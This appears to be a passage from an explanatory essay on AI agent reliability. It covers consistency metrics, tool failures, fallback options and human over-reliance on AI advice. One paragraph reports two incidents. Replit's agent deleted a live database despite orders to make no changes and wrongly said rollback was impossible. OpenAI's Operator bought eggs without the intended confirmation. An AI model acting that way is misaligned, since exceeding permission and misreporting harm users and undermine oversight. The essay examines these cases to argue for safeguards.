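Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released up to May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, on a set of research questions that require web browsing (GAIA) and a simulated airline help desk (τ-bench). If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their score is

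consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)².

Five successes in five attempts score 1 for consistency, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The airline test had just 26 tasks, and a different set of tools around the models might have changed the results.

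Making a model always choose its most likely next word doesn't reliably solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, and it helped some models but not others. Changes to the screen that didn't affect the task also made the agents less reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each request five times, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Most of the leading models handled this well on the airline tasks, but several did much worse on the web questions. The researchers suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a slightly different reading of a web question can start an entirely different search. An agent that handles rewording well in a narrow test may therefore handle it poorly in open-ended work.

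The agents handled broken tools better. When the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, most models recovered and completed nearly as many tasks as before. *Claw-Eval* (2026) raised the rate to 60%, using error messages and delays, and counted how often agents succeeded on all three attempts at a task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main comparison, completed about 77% of tasks at least once but only 56.5% on all three attempts. The failures barely affected whether agents could complete a task at least once, but made them much less likely to complete it every time.

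Most of these faults were easy to notice. But a tool can also return a wrong answer with no error message, for example when a search returns last year's prices. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents catch such silent errors less often and tend to trust the wrong output.

Developers can improve consistency without changing the model. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) identified situations that had preceded failures, then added an instruction or blocked an action whenever one recurred. With these interventions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on both of two attempts in 73.6% of 87 programming and system tasks, up from 64.4%. The share of tasks where it succeeded at least once rose by only 1.2 points. Both researchers work for a company in this business. They also tested a fixed set of rules on 14 tasks. A cheaper model with the rules scored 71.4%, compared with 64.3%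 for Sol without them. That gap is one task, which is weak evidence that the rules carry over to new work.

### Ask, stop, undo or hand over

An agent usually has more time than a car to deal with a problem, and stopping rarely puts anyone in immediate danger. But stopping can leave a job half done. For example, an agent that cancels a customer's flight and stops before booking the new one leaves the customer without a flight.

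| Fallback | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent waits for a person to approve or clarify | People who get too many questions approve without reading |
| Stop | The agent takes no further action | The task may be half finished |
| Undo | The system restores an earlier state | Some effects have already left the system |
| Hand over | A person continues the task | Someone must be available and know what the agent did |

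Asking works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their overall success rate better than earlier models did, but on the web questions they were no better at telling which answers were wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which tasks a person should check.

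Nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read or make leaked data secret again. Cryptocurrency payments to strangers and deletions of files that have no backup are usually final. Other actions, such as booking a hotel room with a cancellation fee, can be undone only at a cost or for a limited time. The system also has to save a copy before the agent changes anything, so that the change can be undone.

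In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin used one to recover the data. Earlier that year, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist who had asked it only to find cheap ones. It skipped the confirmation that OpenAI intended it to seek before a purchase.

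Both cases show why a written instruction is a poor safeguard for an action that is hard to reverse. Only a separate program should have permission to delete or pay, and it should block each action until a person approves it. The simple checker for a driving system works the same way, but a checker for an agent is easier to build because a program can recognise a delete command far more reliably than a camera can recognise a stop arm. The check helps less with emails, where the harm depends on what the text means.

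### Relying on wrong answers

Approval by a person adds little if that person accepts whatever the system suggests. Such over-reliance is a foreseeable misuse of medical AI and chatbots, much as inattention is a foreseeable misuse of driver assistance.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, choosing the right category 46% of the time, but this was still well below their 82% when it was right.

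Training people to use AI doesn't reliably prevent this either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave chatbot advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave business consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had training in using it.

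Researchers have had more success changing how a system presents its answers. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made people think before they saw the AI's suggestion, for example by giving their own answer first. This reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, although some over-reliance remained.

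In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026), FDA guidance on some decision-support software calls for clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. A fluent explanation might appear to meet that aim while making clinicians less likely to check the recommendation, so the underlying test results or sources would be a better basis for review.

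These experiments were short, and most used older models or simulated advice. They can't show whether a warning still works after months of daily use. Drivers in the IIHS study got used to attention reminders, and people who see "I'm not sure" every day may learn to ignore it too.
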